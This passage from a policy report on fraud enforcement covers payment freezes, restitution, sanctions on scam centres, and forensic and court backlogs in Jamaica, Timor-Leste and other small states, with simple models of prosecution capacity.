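A gift card payment has no receiving bank account. Once the victim reads out the code, the fraudster can spend the balance or sell the code, and the issuer can help only if some of the balance is left. Cash is harder to recover because there is no electronic payment to stop after a courier collects it. The FBI received only about 725 complaints in 2025 about couriers who collected gold or cash, but the losses came to $311.8 million, or roughly $430,000 per complaint.

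Cryptocurrency is a larger gap because no bank can recall a completed transfer. Investigators can follow the coins on the blockchain and ask an exchange to freeze them if they arrive there, but a fraudster can move them between private wallets without anyone's permission. INTERPOL's payment-stop system now covers virtual assets as well as ordinary money, according to *Over 5,800 arrests, USD 293 million intercepted in global fraud bust*, but police still need to find a company that can block the transfer.

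The FBI has therefore tried to reach victims before they pay again. In Operation Level Up, agents use complaint data to find people caught in cryptocurrency investment fraud and warn them. They notified 3,780 victims in 2025, and 78 per cent of them did not yet know they were being cheated. The FBI estimates that the warnings saved these people $225.9 million, more than the amount it helped to freeze abroad that year. This estimate depends on how much they would otherwise have sent, which nobody can observe, but some victims were clearly close to losing more, such as a man who was about to cash out $750,000 of retirement savings.

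Fraudsters again target victims who try to get their money back, posing as law firms or officials and offering to recover the losses for a fee. Some have impersonated staff of the FBI's complaint centre. The FBI received more than 10,500 complaints about such recovery scams in 2025, with losses of $1.4 billion, according to ASIS International. The $1.4 billion probably includes much of what the victims lost the first time.

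### I-GRIP and the Timor-Leste recovery

INTERPOL launched its own payment-stop system, Global Rapid Intervention of Payments (I-GRIP), in 2022. It carries urgent requests between police forces in 196 countries. According to INTERPOL, there were more than 1,000 requests a year in 2024 and 2025, or about five per country.

In the best-documented success, a commodity firm in Singapore received an email on 15 July 2024 asking it to pay a supplier through a new account in Timor-Leste. The sender had replaced an "i" in the supplier's email address with an "l", according to the Singapore Police Force's *International Cooperation Leading To The Biggest Recovery Of Over Usd 40 Million* (2024). The firm sent $42.3 million on 19 July and discovered the fraud on 23 July, when the real supplier said it had not been paid.

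The firm went to the police that day, and the police contacted Timor-Leste through I-GRIP. On 24 July they learned that $39 million had been frozen. Timor-Leste's police arrested seven suspects and recovered another $2 million, according to INTERPOL's *Police recover over USD 40 million from international email scam* (2024). In early August the two countries were still arranging to return the money.

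The police worked quickly, but the firm was also lucky. Four days after the transfer, about 92 per cent of the money was still in the account, whereas the Lloyds mules had moved most of theirs within an hour. A sum of that size may have been hard to move out of a small banking market without attracting attention.

The freeze also depended on local authority. Police in Singapore had no power over a bank in Timor-Leste, so Timor-Leste's financial intelligence unit had to act, according to the Egmont Group, the international network of such units. Gibraltar's unit likewise combines I-GRIP with its own power to suspend transactions, according to Payment Expert (2025). If a country has no such power, or nobody on duty to use it, I-GRIP can deliver a request there but cannot stop the payment.

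In another case, a South Korean steel company recovered all of the $3.91 million it had sent to a fraudulent account in Dubai, according to INTERPOL's *USD 439 million recovered in global financial crime operation*. INTERPOL chose to publicise these successes, and both victims were companies. There seems to be no public figure for the share of requests that succeed. Pensioners usually report fraud to local police first, and Kang, a speaker at a banking conference covered by Finextra, said that local police would not use the system unless they knew it existed.

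### Confiscation and restitution

If money isn't frozen in time, fraudsters may spend it on a house, a car or wages. To take the proceeds, a state usually has to win a confiscation case and, if they are abroad, get the other country to enforce the order. Collecting restitution from a convicted offender is a separate problem.

American courts ordered $33.9 billion in restitution in fiscal years 2014 to 2016, and prosecutors' offices collected $2.95 billion in that period, according to *Federal Criminal Restitution* (2018), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO. Some of the money collected was for older orders, so the two figures do not give a true collection rate. At the end of 2016, offenders still owed $110 billion, and prosecutors considered $100 billion of it uncollectible because the offenders could not pay.

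These totals cover all federal crimes and are a decade old. An earlier GAO review covered five financial frauds in which courts had ordered about $568 million in restitution. Up to eight years after sentencing, victims had received about $40 million of that, or 7 per cent. The offenders were company executives and business owners, who were more likely than most to have had assets in the United States. Victims are even less likely to recover money from a Jamaican caller who has spent it at home, as the $12,000 in cash that police found on Lavrick Willocks suggests.

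### Sanctions and seizures against scam-centre owners

A government can stop its country's banks from serving a foreign business without arresting anyone. On 14 October 2025, FinCEN issued a rule that cut the Huione Group, a Cambodian financial conglomerate, off from the American financial system by barring American banks from maintaining accounts that give it access to dollars. American officials do not need Cambodia's permission for this, and other countries' banks have a reason to avoid Huione if they want to keep their own access to dollars.

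On the same day, the United States and Britain imposed sanctions on Chen Zhi, the founder of another Cambodian conglomerate, the Prince Group. American prosecutors charged him with running forced-labour scam compounds and sued to forfeit about 127,000 bitcoin, then worth some $15 billion. Chen was at large, but the bitcoin was already in American custody. That seizure was worth more than 20 times what banks froze through the FBI's procedure in all of 2025. Victims can't receive any of the seized property until a court decides who owns it, and people defrauded in dozens of countries may have claims.

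The FBI and other American agencies have also formed a Scam Center Strike Force. One of its aims is to seize the American internet services and social media accounts that scam centres use. These are directly subject to American law, so the operator's location matters much less.

Such measures have so far shown little sign of reducing the number of scam centres. INTERPOL reported in March 2026 that the centres were still spreading and becoming more sophisticated despite intensified enforcement, with new ones in West Africa, Central America and the Middle East. Police regularly shut centres down, but the centres' leaders hide behind intermediaries and shell companies, according to INTERPOL. Five months is too short to judge the October measures, and nobody knows how fast the industry would have grown without them. But the new locations suggest that some groups move or copy the business when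 pressure rises in one country.

Sanctions work best against organisations that have large assets and need international banking. They would hardly affect a lottery scammer in Montego Bay who receives $2,000 at a time through a cousin in Miami.

### Blocking spoofed calls

American telephone companies have to attach a digital signature to internet-based calls that indicates whether the caller has the right to use the number displayed. The rules also cover the American company that first accepts a call from abroad, so regulators can act against that company even if the caller is in a country that won't cooperate.

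This makes it harder to impersonate a bank or a tax office, but it does little about callers who rent genuine numbers. If Damion Barrett's group had the right to use its American numbers, a signature would only have confirmed that right. To stop such calls, the company that rents out the lines has to check its customers and cut off those who attract complaints.

Police can also close services that sell spoofing, which lets callers display false numbers. Westmore and Owen describe one called Russian Comms, which charged £350 a month, payable in cryptocurrency. Britain's National Crime Agency shut it down in 2024. Closing a service like this affects all its customers at once, including those abroad, but another seller can replace it.

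British figures give an idea of how much call blocking could achieve. In 2024, 16 per cent of the country's authorised push payment frauds, in which the victim is tricked into making the transfer, started with calls or texts. These cases accounted for 36 per cent of the losses. Call blocking cannot prevent the 70 per cent of cases that started on online platforms, and some callers would switch to messaging apps if their calls were blocked.

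### National schemes for banks and other companies

The National Crime Agency estimates that more than 75 per cent of reported fraud in Britain is committed partly or wholly from abroad. But British law still applies to the bank that sends the victim's money and, often, to the bank where a local money mule receives it.

Since October 2024, British banks and payment firms have generally had to refund victims of authorised push payment fraud, up to £85,000 a claim. The sending and receiving firms each pay half, so a bank that opens accounts for money mules now bears part of the cost. The rule covers only payments within Britain, so it doesn't protect a victim who sends money straight to an account in Jamaica.

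The rule also gives less protection against the small frauds that AI makes profitable. Firms may withhold the first £100 of a claim, and only four of 21 major banks had agreed to cover that amount when the rule took effect, according to a news report that Westmore and Owen cite. By estimates in the same report, between a quarter and a third of these frauds take less than £100.

It is unclear whether the rule has reduced fraud overall. According to INTERPOL, the City of London Police recorded a 33 per cent rise in fraud losses, to about $3.5 billion, in its 2024–25 assessment. But that total includes many other kinds of fraud, and the rule was in force for only part of the period.

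The evidence is better on where the money goes when controls tighten. Smaller payment firms handled just over 8 per cent of instant payments in Britain in 2023 but received 53 per cent of the fraudulent ones. In the Lloyds data, nearly a fifth of the payments out of mule accounts were made by debit card, some of them to money-transfer services and cryptocurrency exchanges. Experts expected that share to rise as banks checked transfers more closely under the new rule. The Lloyds data predates the rule, so it identifies likely ways around the controls but doesn't prove that the rule caused fraudsters to use them.

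Since July 2025, police in Singapore have been able to order a bank to restrict a customer's account if they believe the customer is about to pay a scammer and attempts to persuade the customer not to have failed. This could help people who still trust the scammer, as most of those warned in Operation Level Up did. The order applies to banks in Singapore, so it works wherever the scammer is.

Fraud losses in Singapore fell to about $721 million in 2025, according to INTERPOL. But the new power existed for only half of that year, and the country introduced other measures around the same time. A few large cases can also change the total. The commodity firm's $42.3 million would have been about 6 per cent of the 2025 figure.

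Australia's National Anti-Scam Centre reported that scam losses fell by about 26 per cent in 2024, to A$2.03 billion. The centre brings together government, banks, telephone companies and online platforms to share reports and block scams. Parliament did not pass a law imposing duties on these companies until February 2025, so the law cannot have caused the fall. Voluntary cooperation may have helped, but there is no comparable country without it to use as a control.

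### Civil action by regulators

A consumer regulator that cannot reach a fraudster abroad can still sue a domestic company that the fraudster used. In 2017 Western Union agreed to pay $586 million to settle cases brought by the FTC and the Justice Department, which had accused it of letting fraudsters, including lottery scammers, collect victims' money through its agents for years. The money went towards compensating victims, many of whom had paid fraudsters who would never face an American court.

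The FTC's long record of difficult cross-border actions looks less discouraging in light of its suits against money transfer companies. A suit against one company can affect thousands of frauds, and the company has the money to pay. The company also has to improve its checks in every country where its agents hand out cash, although the court's authority comes from the company's presence in the United States.

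Financial regulators have similar powers. In the 2025 fiscal year, FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in civil penalties on TD Bank, a casino and a cash-transport business. The penalties were for breaking rules on money laundering and reporting, and unlike the Western Union settlement, they did not create a fund to compensate fraud victims.

Regulators can use this approach only against companies that would be hurt by ignoring them, such as a bank with branches in New York, which will probably comply. An anonymous launderer on Telegram will ignore the lawsuit. Troy Murray's switch to gift cards suggests that stricter checks at transfer companies may be one reason fraudsters now ask for gift cards and cryptocurrency.

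### Accounts closed by AI companies

AI companies can act across borders without going to court. When OpenAI closed the accounts of the scam group in Cambodia, it was enforcing its own terms of service against a customer, so it didn't need an extradition request or help from the Cambodian police. Anthropic has closed fraudsters' accounts in the same way.

Neither company has shown that the people it banned stopped committing fraud. Most could probably continue by opening another account, switching to one of the cheap models that complied in the F-Secure experiment, or downloading a model.

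Closing a fraudster's AI account is likely to do more damage to the fraud if messaging companies act at the same time. A romance-baiting worker who loses ChatGPT can continue the conversation with another model, but if the worker also loses the WhatsApp account, they may lose contact with people whose trust they spent weeks building. The Cambodian case began with a lead from WhatsApp, so the companies already share some of the necessary information. They may also have evidence that police need, so there is reason to preserve an account's records before closing it.

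### Whether these measures do more than prosecution

The amounts of money involved make a strong case for freezing accounts. Banks froze $172 million in foreign accounts through the FBI's procedure in 2025 alone. The known restitution orders against the extradited lottery scammers total about $14.4 million over more than a decade of cases, and their victims will probably never receive most of it. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of freezes, because much of the frozen money belonged to businesses and not all of it will be returned. But a freeze takes days, while most of the extraditions took years.

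These measures can also discourage newcomers by reducing G, the amount a fraudster keeps from each payer. In the earlier example of a $35 fraud, the fraudster recovered $500 in setup costs after 25,000 contacts. If banks stopped half of the payments, average earnings would fall from two cents per contact to a quarter of a cent. The fraudster would then need 200,000 contacts to recover the $500, and many beginners would give up long before that.

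Banks freeze under 4 per cent of reported losses, and almost none of the frozen money comes from $35 payments. A freeze that requires an FBI employee, two financial intelligence units and a foreign bank costs far more than $35. To stop small frauds in large numbers, banks would have to detect and hold suspicious payments automatically.

A lottery scam would still be very profitable if half of the victims' payments failed. If one person in a hundred tried to pay $5,000, the scammer would collect an average of $25 for each person contacted, while buying the name and paying someone to make the call costs less than $2.

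Critics object that blocking payments leaves the offender free to try again. A fraudster whose transfer fails can phone the same victim the next day and ask for gift cards. Unlike a refund rule, a prison sentence stops that person from calling for several years, and it may also stop threats like those Sanjay Williams made against a victim's sons.

The measures also burden companies and their customers. Banks can recover the cost of refunds and extra checks through fees, so careful customers pay for part of the fraud. Automatic holds will delay some honest payments, and some people may lose access to accounts that resemble mule accounts. Honest accounts and mule accounts are difficult to tell apart, since about a fifth of the mule accounts in the Lloyds data were more than five years old. In Britain, banks and payment firms share the cost of refunds, while the online platforms where most of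 these frauds begin pay nothing under the same rule.

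## What small states can and cannot do

A request to extradite a suspect, hand over phone records or freeze funds achieves nothing until officials in the country receiving it act on it. In the lottery-scam cases, those officials work in Jamaica, which has about 2.8 million people. Many Caribbean and Pacific states have far fewer. A small state can copy a larger country's laws fairly easily, but it struggles to employ enough specialists to use them.

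### What it takes to answer one request

A request for records needs a lawyer in the central authority and an order from a judge. If the investigators also want the messages on a suspect's phone, the local police have to seize the phone, and a forensic analyst has to copy its data in a way that a court will accept. If a neighbour is willing to testify, the police may have to protect her.

| Need | Minimum in any state | What grows with the number of cases |
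|---|---|---|
| Law | An up-to-date statute | Very little |
| Central authority | A lawyer who knows the procedure, and a deputy | Requests to check |
| Digital forensics | A laboratory, software and at least two analysts | Devices to copy and search |
| Prosecutors | Someone trained in fraud and extradition | Applications and hearings |
| Court time | A judge and a courtroom | Hearings and appeals |
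| Bank cooperation | An office with the power to freeze accounts | Payments to trace |
| Witness protection | Safe housing, perhaps abroad | Witnesses to protect |

The minimum staff a country needs hardly depends on its population. Both cybercrime conventions, for example, require a contact point that is available 24 hours a day, seven days a week. Covering those 168 hours takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, or at least five to allow for illness and leave. Grenada has roughly 115,000 people, so five is the same share of its population as nearly 15,000 would be in the United States. A small state can give the night shift to a police officer with other duties, but that officer must know how to get a chat history preserved.

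Witness protection is also harder on a small island, where a witness can hardly move to a town in which nobody knows her.

Money can make up for some of the limits of being small. The Cayman Islands is a rich British territory with fewer than 100,000 people. Its public prosecutor received over 2,300 requests for charging decisions in 2024 and brought more than 130 indictments in the Grand Court, according to the Cayman Islands DPP's *DPP Annual Report for 2024* (2025). The office also handles international matters, financial crime and witness care. Grenada has a similar population but much less money for such an office.

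### Jamaica's laws and its forensic backlog

Jamaica's written law largely meets international standards against money laundering. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets those standards, found Jamaica compliant or largely compliant with 37 of its 40 recommendations in *Jamaica's progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering and terrorist financing* (2024). FATF gives Jamaica the top rating on mutual legal assistance and extradition, and the second-highest on foreign requests to freeze and confiscate assets. But these ratings assess the rules, so they don't show how long a foreign police force waits for Jamaica to answer a request.

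Jamaica's government can act quickly when a request is complete. A foreign ministry official told a court that the 14 American extradition requests in the North Dakota lottery-scam case arrived on 18 February with several boxes of papers (The Gleaner, 2016). Jamaica issued the arrest warrants 11 days later. Most of the two-year wait for those warrants therefore came before the formal requests reached Kingston, although the two governments may have discussed drafts earlier.

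Local trials depend on a much slower part of the system. In June 2023 the circuit court in Trelawny, a parish in the north-west, began a sitting with 161 cases. It disposed of 71 in the first four weeks, but in 52 of those the prosecutors offered no evidence, so the chief justice, Bryan Sykes, acquitted everyone accused. All 52 were for possessing identity information, an offence Jamaica created in 2013 to make scammers easier to convict.

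The prosecutors did not have reports on the phones and computers that police had seized. Only one police unit, the Communication Forensics and Cybercrime Division, produces them. Paula Llewellyn, then Director of Public Prosecutions, told the Jamaica Observer that some cases on the list dated from 2014 and were missing only this report. The division had not assigned an analyst to some of these cases. Some devices had gone unexamined for so long that nobody could recover evidence from them.

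The Gleaner's *Loophole allowing accused scammers to walk free* (2023) gives slightly different numbers, reporting that 53 of the 66 identity-information cases due for trial, or about four out of five, had collapsed.

Anthony McLaughlin, head of the police branch responsible, said the cybercrime unit took on more than 3,000 cases a year and found the volume "sometimes overwhelming" (Thomas, 2023, *‘We have the capacity to produce the reports’*). Llewellyn also blamed the loss of trained analysts, who can earn more elsewhere in Jamaica or abroad and see little chance of promotion. Neither said how many analysts there were.

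St Elizabeth had the same problem as Trelawny. Three people's cases there had been before the court since October 2017 and still had no analyst, according to Radio Jamaica News' *Lottery scam cases reportedly being stalled due to lack of workers*. In Jamaica Observer's *Bunting condemns delays in lottery scamming cases* (2023), Peter Bunting, by then in opposition, extrapolated from Trelawny to perhaps hundreds of such cases nationwide. His figure is a guess based on one parish, where scamming is probably more common than in most.

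The courts aim to finish a case within two years, but defence lawyers told Thomas that their clients often wait five years or more. The collapse of these cases was fair to defendants, many of whom say they are innocent. It may also have given some guilty people protection from prosecution abroad, because Jamaica's rules on previous acquittals apply to extradition and to requests for evidence. An acquittal for possessing a list of names would not necessarily cover calls the defendant made from it, so American prosecutors could still have a case. But defence lawyers would have a new argument against extradition or sharing evidence.

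#### How many suspects end up convicted

Police figures from Jamaica allow an estimate of how often lottery scam cases succeed. Between 2016 and 2023, police arrested 450 people for lottery scamming and charged more than 400 of them. Courts convicted 62 people, and Jamaica extradited 29 (Witter, *Police say lottery scammers have increased methods of data mining*).

At most 15 per cent of those charged had been convicted, though some cases were presumably still open. In Trelawny, 52 cases collapsed in four weeks, which is close to the number of convictions in the whole country in eight years.

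The total of 450 arrests looks low, since police had reported more than 500 in the first two years of the 2013 Act. Either arrests fell sharply or the two counts cover different things. The 29 extraditions, however, are more than twice the 11 or so found in public accounts of individual cases for those years.

#### Changes since 2023

Buying equipment did not prevent the collapse, because new computers don't help a case that has no analyst. In March 2023, just over two months before the Trelawny sitting, the security ministry gave the forensic division computers, hard drives, scanners and other equipment worth more than J$30 million, or roughly US$200,000 (Jamaica Observer's *Police’s Communication Forensics and Cybercrime Division gets $30 million worth of equipment* (2023)).

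McLaughlin promised more staff and a complete overhaul. The Jamaica Observer's *Faster verdicts, lower backlog* (2026) suggests that the courts have improved since. But a lower backlog is ambiguous evidence, because throwing out 52 old cases shortens the list as much as trying them.

The police keep seizing more devices. In March 2026, their Anti-Lottery Scam Unit searched three men's homes in Portland and took electronic devices, cars and cash, according to North Coast Times' *3 Charged for Lottery Scamming in Portland* (2026).

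Jamaica has a second group of forensic specialists, at its Major Organised Crime and Anti-Corruption Agency (MOCA). MOCA's *Cyber Crime* says they examine digital media and give expert evidence in court. They might take some of the overflow, but the agency is small. One monthly edition of MOCA's *Performance Report* lists ten people charged since January 2024, only one of them by its cybercrime team.

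The number of prosecutors in Jamaica's Office of the Director of Public Prosecutions (DPP) has grown from about 27 around 2010, according to a government release, JIS's *DPP's Office Disposed of 15,000 Cases since 2017!* (2025). The 15,000 cases average about 1,800 a year. The DPP is also responsible for mutual legal assistance and extradition, according to a Caribbean National Weekly article on the search for the next DPP, so foreign requests compete with Jamaican cases for the office's time.

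### Timor-Leste and the Pacific islands

Scam groups can choose a country because its police and regulators are overstretched. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) calls this "jurisdiction shopping", according to Tatoli's *UNODC warns Timor-Leste vulnerable to expansion of global cybercrime networks* (2026). The groups often arrive as foreign investors with seemingly legitimate businesses.

Timor-Leste has 1.3 million people and is one of the world's poorest countries. In September 2025 UNODC warned that syndicates might be setting up a scam centre there, according to Reuters' *Crime syndicates may be setting up scam centre in Timor Leste* (2025). Police had just raided a suspected centre in Oecusse, a remote exclave whose government had opened a free trade zone for digital businesses the previous December. The people they detained came from Indonesia, Malaysia and China, and UNODC could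 not tell whether traffickers had brought them there. In Khaosod English's *UN Report Says Scam Centers Are Spreading in East Timor* (2025), UNODC's Benedikt Hofmann compares the activity to the early stages of Southeast Asia's scam industry.

The warning proved correct within a year. Between 26 June and 5 August 2026, police closed 16 sites and detained 357 foreigners of eight nationalities, according to Hoje Macau's *Timor-Leste* (2026). Relative to population, that would be more than 90,000 detentions in the United States. Fourteen sites were in Dili municipality, home to the capital, and two were in neighbouring Liquiça. None was in Oecusse, so the government could not have solved the problem by watching only the free trade zone.

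The raids show that a small state can act against scamming gangs. Before the raids, Interaksyon's *Asia’s scamming gangs target Timor-Leste as their next frontier* suggested that the gangs "may have misjudged" the country. Hundreds of foreign workers are hard to hide in a small capital. The country's financial intelligence unit had also acted fast in 2024, when it froze $39 million at Singapore's request.

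Trying 357 people is much harder. All of them went before a court, which sent 13 to prison to await trial. Most of the rest had to report regularly, stay in the country or post bail. The authorities now have to use interviews and phones in many languages to work out who ran the sites, who worked there willingly and who was a trafficking victim. Timor-Leste has little experience with this. According to the US State Department's *2025 Trafficking in Persons Report*, it had gone three years without prosecuting anyone for trafficking, although it was investigating more suspects.

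A local court-monitoring group called the scam centres a threat to national security and asked the government for a clear and firm response, according to RTP's *Centros de fraude `online` são ameaça à segurança nacional timorense* (2026). In September the prime minister, Xanana Gusmão, said the government was arranging with embassies to deport suspects, according to Executive Digest's *Governo timorense prepara deportação de cidadãos suspeitos de atividades ilegais 'online'* (2026).

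Deportation saves the courts hundreds of trials, and a suspect's home country may be able to prosecute. But the seized phones and computers stay in Dili. If China or Indonesia wants to try a deported manager, it will probably have to ask Timor-Leste for the evidence, and Timor-Leste will need analysts and equipment to provide it. The Dili Weekly's *Government Needs to Modernise Equipment to Combat Online Crime* (2026) suggests that Timor-Leste does not yet have the equipment.

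INTERPOL has evidence that scam operations linked to East Asia are also moving into Pacific island states, where they exploit weak oversight and fraudulent visa arrangements. It suspects that similar networks use shell companies, special economic zones and schemes that sell citizenship to investors. Grenada and several of its neighbours sell citizenship too. Buying citizenship may protect someone from extradition if the country refuses to surrender its own nationals.

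Checking investors and visas is probably the cheapest form of enforcement for a small state. A licensing official who turns away one shell company may save the courts from dealing with a hundred of its workers. These checks are difficult because the government wants the investment and a fraudulent investor will have convincing papers.

### Sharing the work across a region

Small states already share some institutions. Six independent states in the eastern Caribbean and three British territories share a superior court, the Eastern Caribbean Supreme Court, so none of them has to recruit a full bench of judges alone. The Caribbean Community (CARICOM) has tried to make it easier for separate countries to cooperate.

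CARICOM's arrest warrant treaty shows how slowly regional agreements can take effect. The treaty came into force in July 2018, and CARICOM (2017) lists ratifications by Barbados, Guyana and Grenada. Guyana and Grenada each took about seven years after ratifying to put it into national law. Guyana ratified in July 2018 and published the Parliament of Guyana's *CARICOM Arrest Warrant Act 2025* (2025) in June 2025. Grenada ratified in June 2019 and passed the Parliament of Grenada's *CARICOM Arrest Warrant Act 2026* (2026) in 2026. According to the Parliament of Grenada's explanatory notes, Grenada's foreign minister must also recognise that another member has passed such a law, so a delay in one country holds up the others.

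Antigua and Barbuda has since joined the CARICOM Arrest Warrant Treaty, according to Davis (*Antigua and Barbuda formalizes accession to CARICOM Arrest Warrant Treaty*). Jamaica is not on CARICOM's list of ratifications, but the list also omits Antigua and Barbuda, so it may be out of date. The warrant only helps if a suspect is in another Caribbean state.

The region's treaty on evidence, set out in the Parliament of Guyana's *Caribbean Treaty on Mutual Legal Assistance in Serious Criminal Matters*, covers any crime with a possible prison term of at least 12 months, so an ordinary fraud should qualify. But a prosecutor in Saint Lucia who used it to ask Jamaica for the contents of a phone would depend on the same forensic division that kept Trelawny waiting.

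A shared forensic laboratory would deal with the shortage more directly. Suppose each analyst has a 20 per cent chance of leaving in any year, independently of the others. A national laboratory with two analysts then has a 36 per cent chance of losing at least half its staff in a year. Ten countries that pooled their 20 analysts would still lose four people in an average year, but the chance of losing at least half the staff would be only about 0.3 per cent. A larger laboratory can also offer promotion, and Llewellyn named the lack of it as one reason analysts leave.

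Pooling analysts in a shared laboratory would not raise their total number. The countries would have to agree whose cases come first, and their courts would have to accept reports from a laboratory abroad. If an analyst had to fly to each trial, travel would use up some of the time that pooling saved.

Richer states can also lend staff. A seconded prosecutor fills a vacancy at once, but she needs permission to appear in local courts and usually goes home after a year or two. The post is then vacant again unless she has trained a successor who stays.

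Joint work with American agencies has had mixed results in Jamaica. Project JOLT had seized only $1.1 million three years after its launch. The police's Fugitive Apprehension Team has done better. According to The Gleaner (2018), it received American awards after catching 14 defendants. The United States had requested the same number in the North Dakota case. A small team can finish catching 14 named people, but a forensic laboratory needs permanent staff because it gets new devices every week.

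Some foreign aid pays for training and research. Japan supports an INTERPOL project on AI-generated media that includes Timor-Leste, and Britain funds INTERPOL's work against cybercrime in Africa. Training is useful, but it also makes analysts more attractive to other employers, so they may leave if donors pay for courses without raising salaries.

A national anti-scam centre like Australia's could suit small states. A small island typically has only a few banks and telephone companies, so one official with the right contacts and legal powers could handle much of the sharing of reports between them and the police. In Africa, the lack of such sharing creates "a dangerous blind spot", according to INTERPOL (2026). The centre could stop payments into local accounts, but it could not protect an American who pays a money mule in Miami.

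### Who should pay

Under the treaty between the United States and Jamaica, the country that answers a request for evidence pays most of the ordinary costs. That is fair if the two countries send each other similar numbers of similar requests, but less fair if the victims live mostly in one country and the callers in the other.

The case for having the victims' countries pay is that they benefit. Americans reported $194.1 million in losses to lottery, sweepstakes and inheritance fraud in 2025. The equipment that Jamaica bought for its forensic division in 2023 cost about a thousandth of that. If the United States had paid for it, preventing a thousandth of such losses would have covered the cost. The imbalance is even greater in Asia. UNODC estimates that scams cost people in East and Southeast Asia, Australia and New Zealand as much as $114.1 billion in 2025 (Koroleva, 2026, *UN Report Details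 Southeast Asia’s Interconnected Criminal Economy*). That is dozens of times Timor-Leste's annual economic output.

On the other hand, every state has a basic duty to police its own territory, and Jamaica would also gain from less scamming because gangs fight over the proceeds. Some of the stolen money also goes into houses, cars and shops in Jamaica. A government that expected foreigners to pay for enforcement might cut its own spending on it.

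Foreign money can also distort priorities. If the United States paid Jamaica for each request it answered, analysts would have a reason to put off Jamaican murder cases. According to Llewellyn, scam trials are already delayed partly because other cases take priority, so giving priority to paid requests would delay other cases further.

Richer states could sensibly help pay analysts' salaries over many years, on condition that the analysts also work on local cases. Judges and prosecutors should stay on the local budget, since a defendant could reasonably doubt a court's impartiality if the requesting state paid for it. Confiscated proceeds are unlikely to cover much of the cost, and victims have a better claim to them than the police do.

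### Whether extradition keeps local courts weak

Extradition saves a small state a trial and, if the court convicts, years of prison costs. It also avoids the forensic backlog when the American evidence is strong enough that the suspect's phone doesn't need to be examined. But it still uses local staff. In the North Dakota case, a senior deputy director of public prosecutions represented the United States in a Jamaican court, and the eight suspects fought extradition for more than a year.

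Critics could argue that extradition also removes the pressure on Jamaica to improve its own enforcement. If the biggest cases go to Florida or North Dakota, Jamaican prosecutors get less practice with complex fraud, and the government can point to the extraditions when voters ask what it is doing about fraud.

Extradition does not seem to have caused the weakness. Some of the forensic reports missing in Trelawny had been outstanding since 2014, before Jamaica surrendered its first lottery scammer in February 2015. Jamaica also extradited only about one in 16 of the 450 people arrested from 2016 to 2023, so the local courts still had to deal with nearly everyone.

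Extradition may make the weakness easier to tolerate. This matters most for small frauds, which are unlikely to lead to an extradition request, so the offenders will go untried if the local courts can't try them.

### Fines, jobs and local tolerance

Sykes thinks scammers work out the likely fine and treat it as a business cost. He told The Gleaner that they expect to pay J$200,000 (about US$1,300) and go back to scamming. To discourage this, he fined one young man J$800,000 (about US$5,200), with two years in prison if he did not pay.

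The low conviction rate offsets much of the increase in fines. If 15 per cent of people charged are convicted, a fine of J$200,000 averages J$30,000 per person charged, or roughly US$200. The higher fine raises this average to about US$800, which a scammer might take from a single victim. If every charge led to a conviction, the average would be the full US$5,200. These figures leave out prison, extradition and years of waiting for trial, which also deter people. But at the current conviction rate, finishing more cases would probably deter more fraud than raising fines again.

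Policing may also have limited effect where young people have few other ways to earn as much. INTERPOL says that low start-up costs attract people from a wide range of economic backgrounds, and that recruiters and money mules in Asia and the Pacific are often unemployed young people. Jobs would probably keep some of them out of fraud but would not stop everyone, since the men a Montego Bay court sentenced in 2015 included a bar operator and a wood carver.

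Neighbours may tolerate scamming because the victims are far away and the money is spent nearby. Where the scammers' friends have guns, neighbours may also keep quiet out of fear. It is hard to tell which is the reason, but either way few people will testify. The offence of possessing identity information was meant to let prosecutors win cases without that testimony, but when the list of names is on a phone, the case depends on the forensic laboratory.

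### Which shortages AI would worsen and which it could ease

AI is likely to worsen the shortage of forensic analysts more than other shortages. More offenders means more seized phones and computers to examine. If a fraudster runs a downloaded model at home, only the local laboratory can recover the prompts. Defendants can also claim more plausibly that a recording or message is fake, so analysts have another question to answer in court. Analysts who learn to use AI tools well will also get even better job offers elsewhere.

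AI could do most to ease the shortage of translators. Police in Dili who have phones with messages in Chinese, Vietnamese and Burmese can get a rough translation at once and decide which messages a human interpreter should check. AI can also search data copied from a phone for lists of names, and help a central authority that has one lawyer find what is missing from a request. But police need to know how to use these tools, and INTERPOL's survey of 36 African countries found that their police forces' readiness for AI was "alarmingly low".

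AI helps much less with the physical and legal parts of the work. Someone still has to collect the phone, unlock it, record who has handled it and swear to the result. Suppose these tasks take 40 per cent of an analyst's time, and AI cuts the other 60 per cent by three-quarters. Each case would take 55 per cent as long, so the same staff could finish about 1.8 times as many. A unit that could just keep up with 3,000 cases a year would manage about 5,450. If AI also doubled the number of cases to 6,000, the backlog would grow by about 550 a year.

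## Whether prosecution can keep up with the number of frauds

The backlog of fraud cases grows whenever new cases arrive faster than officials finish them. Each case has to pass through several offices in turn, so the slowest office limits how many cases a country can finish in a year, even if the other offices add staff.

### A worked example

Suppose a country's investigators receive 100 fraud cases a year. For each case, one office obtains evidence from abroad, a laboratory examines the suspect's phone, and a court holds a trial. The office can handle 110 cases a year, the laboratory 120 and the court 130, so the country keeps up.

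| Situation | Cases arriving | Evidence office | Laboratory | Court | Backlog growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 110 | 120 | 130 | 0 |
| Arrivals double | 200 | 110 | 120 | 130 | 90 |
| Evidence requests take half the work | 200 | 220 | 120 | 130 | 80 |
| Laboratory also doubles its capacity | 200 | 220 | 240 | 130 | 70 |
| Court also doubles its capacity | 200 | 220 | 240 | 260 | 0 |

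When the number of new cases doubles, the evidence office falls behind by 90 cases a year. Halving the work on each request lets the office keep up, but it then sends 200 cases a year to a laboratory that can examine only 120, so the backlog grows there by 80 a year instead. After five years, 400 cases would be waiting, compared with 450 if the work on each request had not been halved.

The example assumes that the reform saves staff time. Part of the time a request takes is spent waiting for a hearing date or a company's reply. If the reform shortens only this waiting, each case ends some months sooner, but the office still handles 110 cases a year and the backlog still grows by 90. Quicker replies would still help individual cases, since companies delete records.

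Delays also build up before arrivals reach the limit, because cases arrive unevenly and some take much longer than others. In the simplest textbook model of a random queue, the average number of cases waiting or in progress at one step is a/(c − a), where a is the number arriving each year and c is the number the step can handle. With 100 arrivals and a capacity of 110, the evidence office is already nearly full and has 10 cases on average. If fraud rises 5 per cent, bringing arrivals to 105, the average about doubles, to 21.

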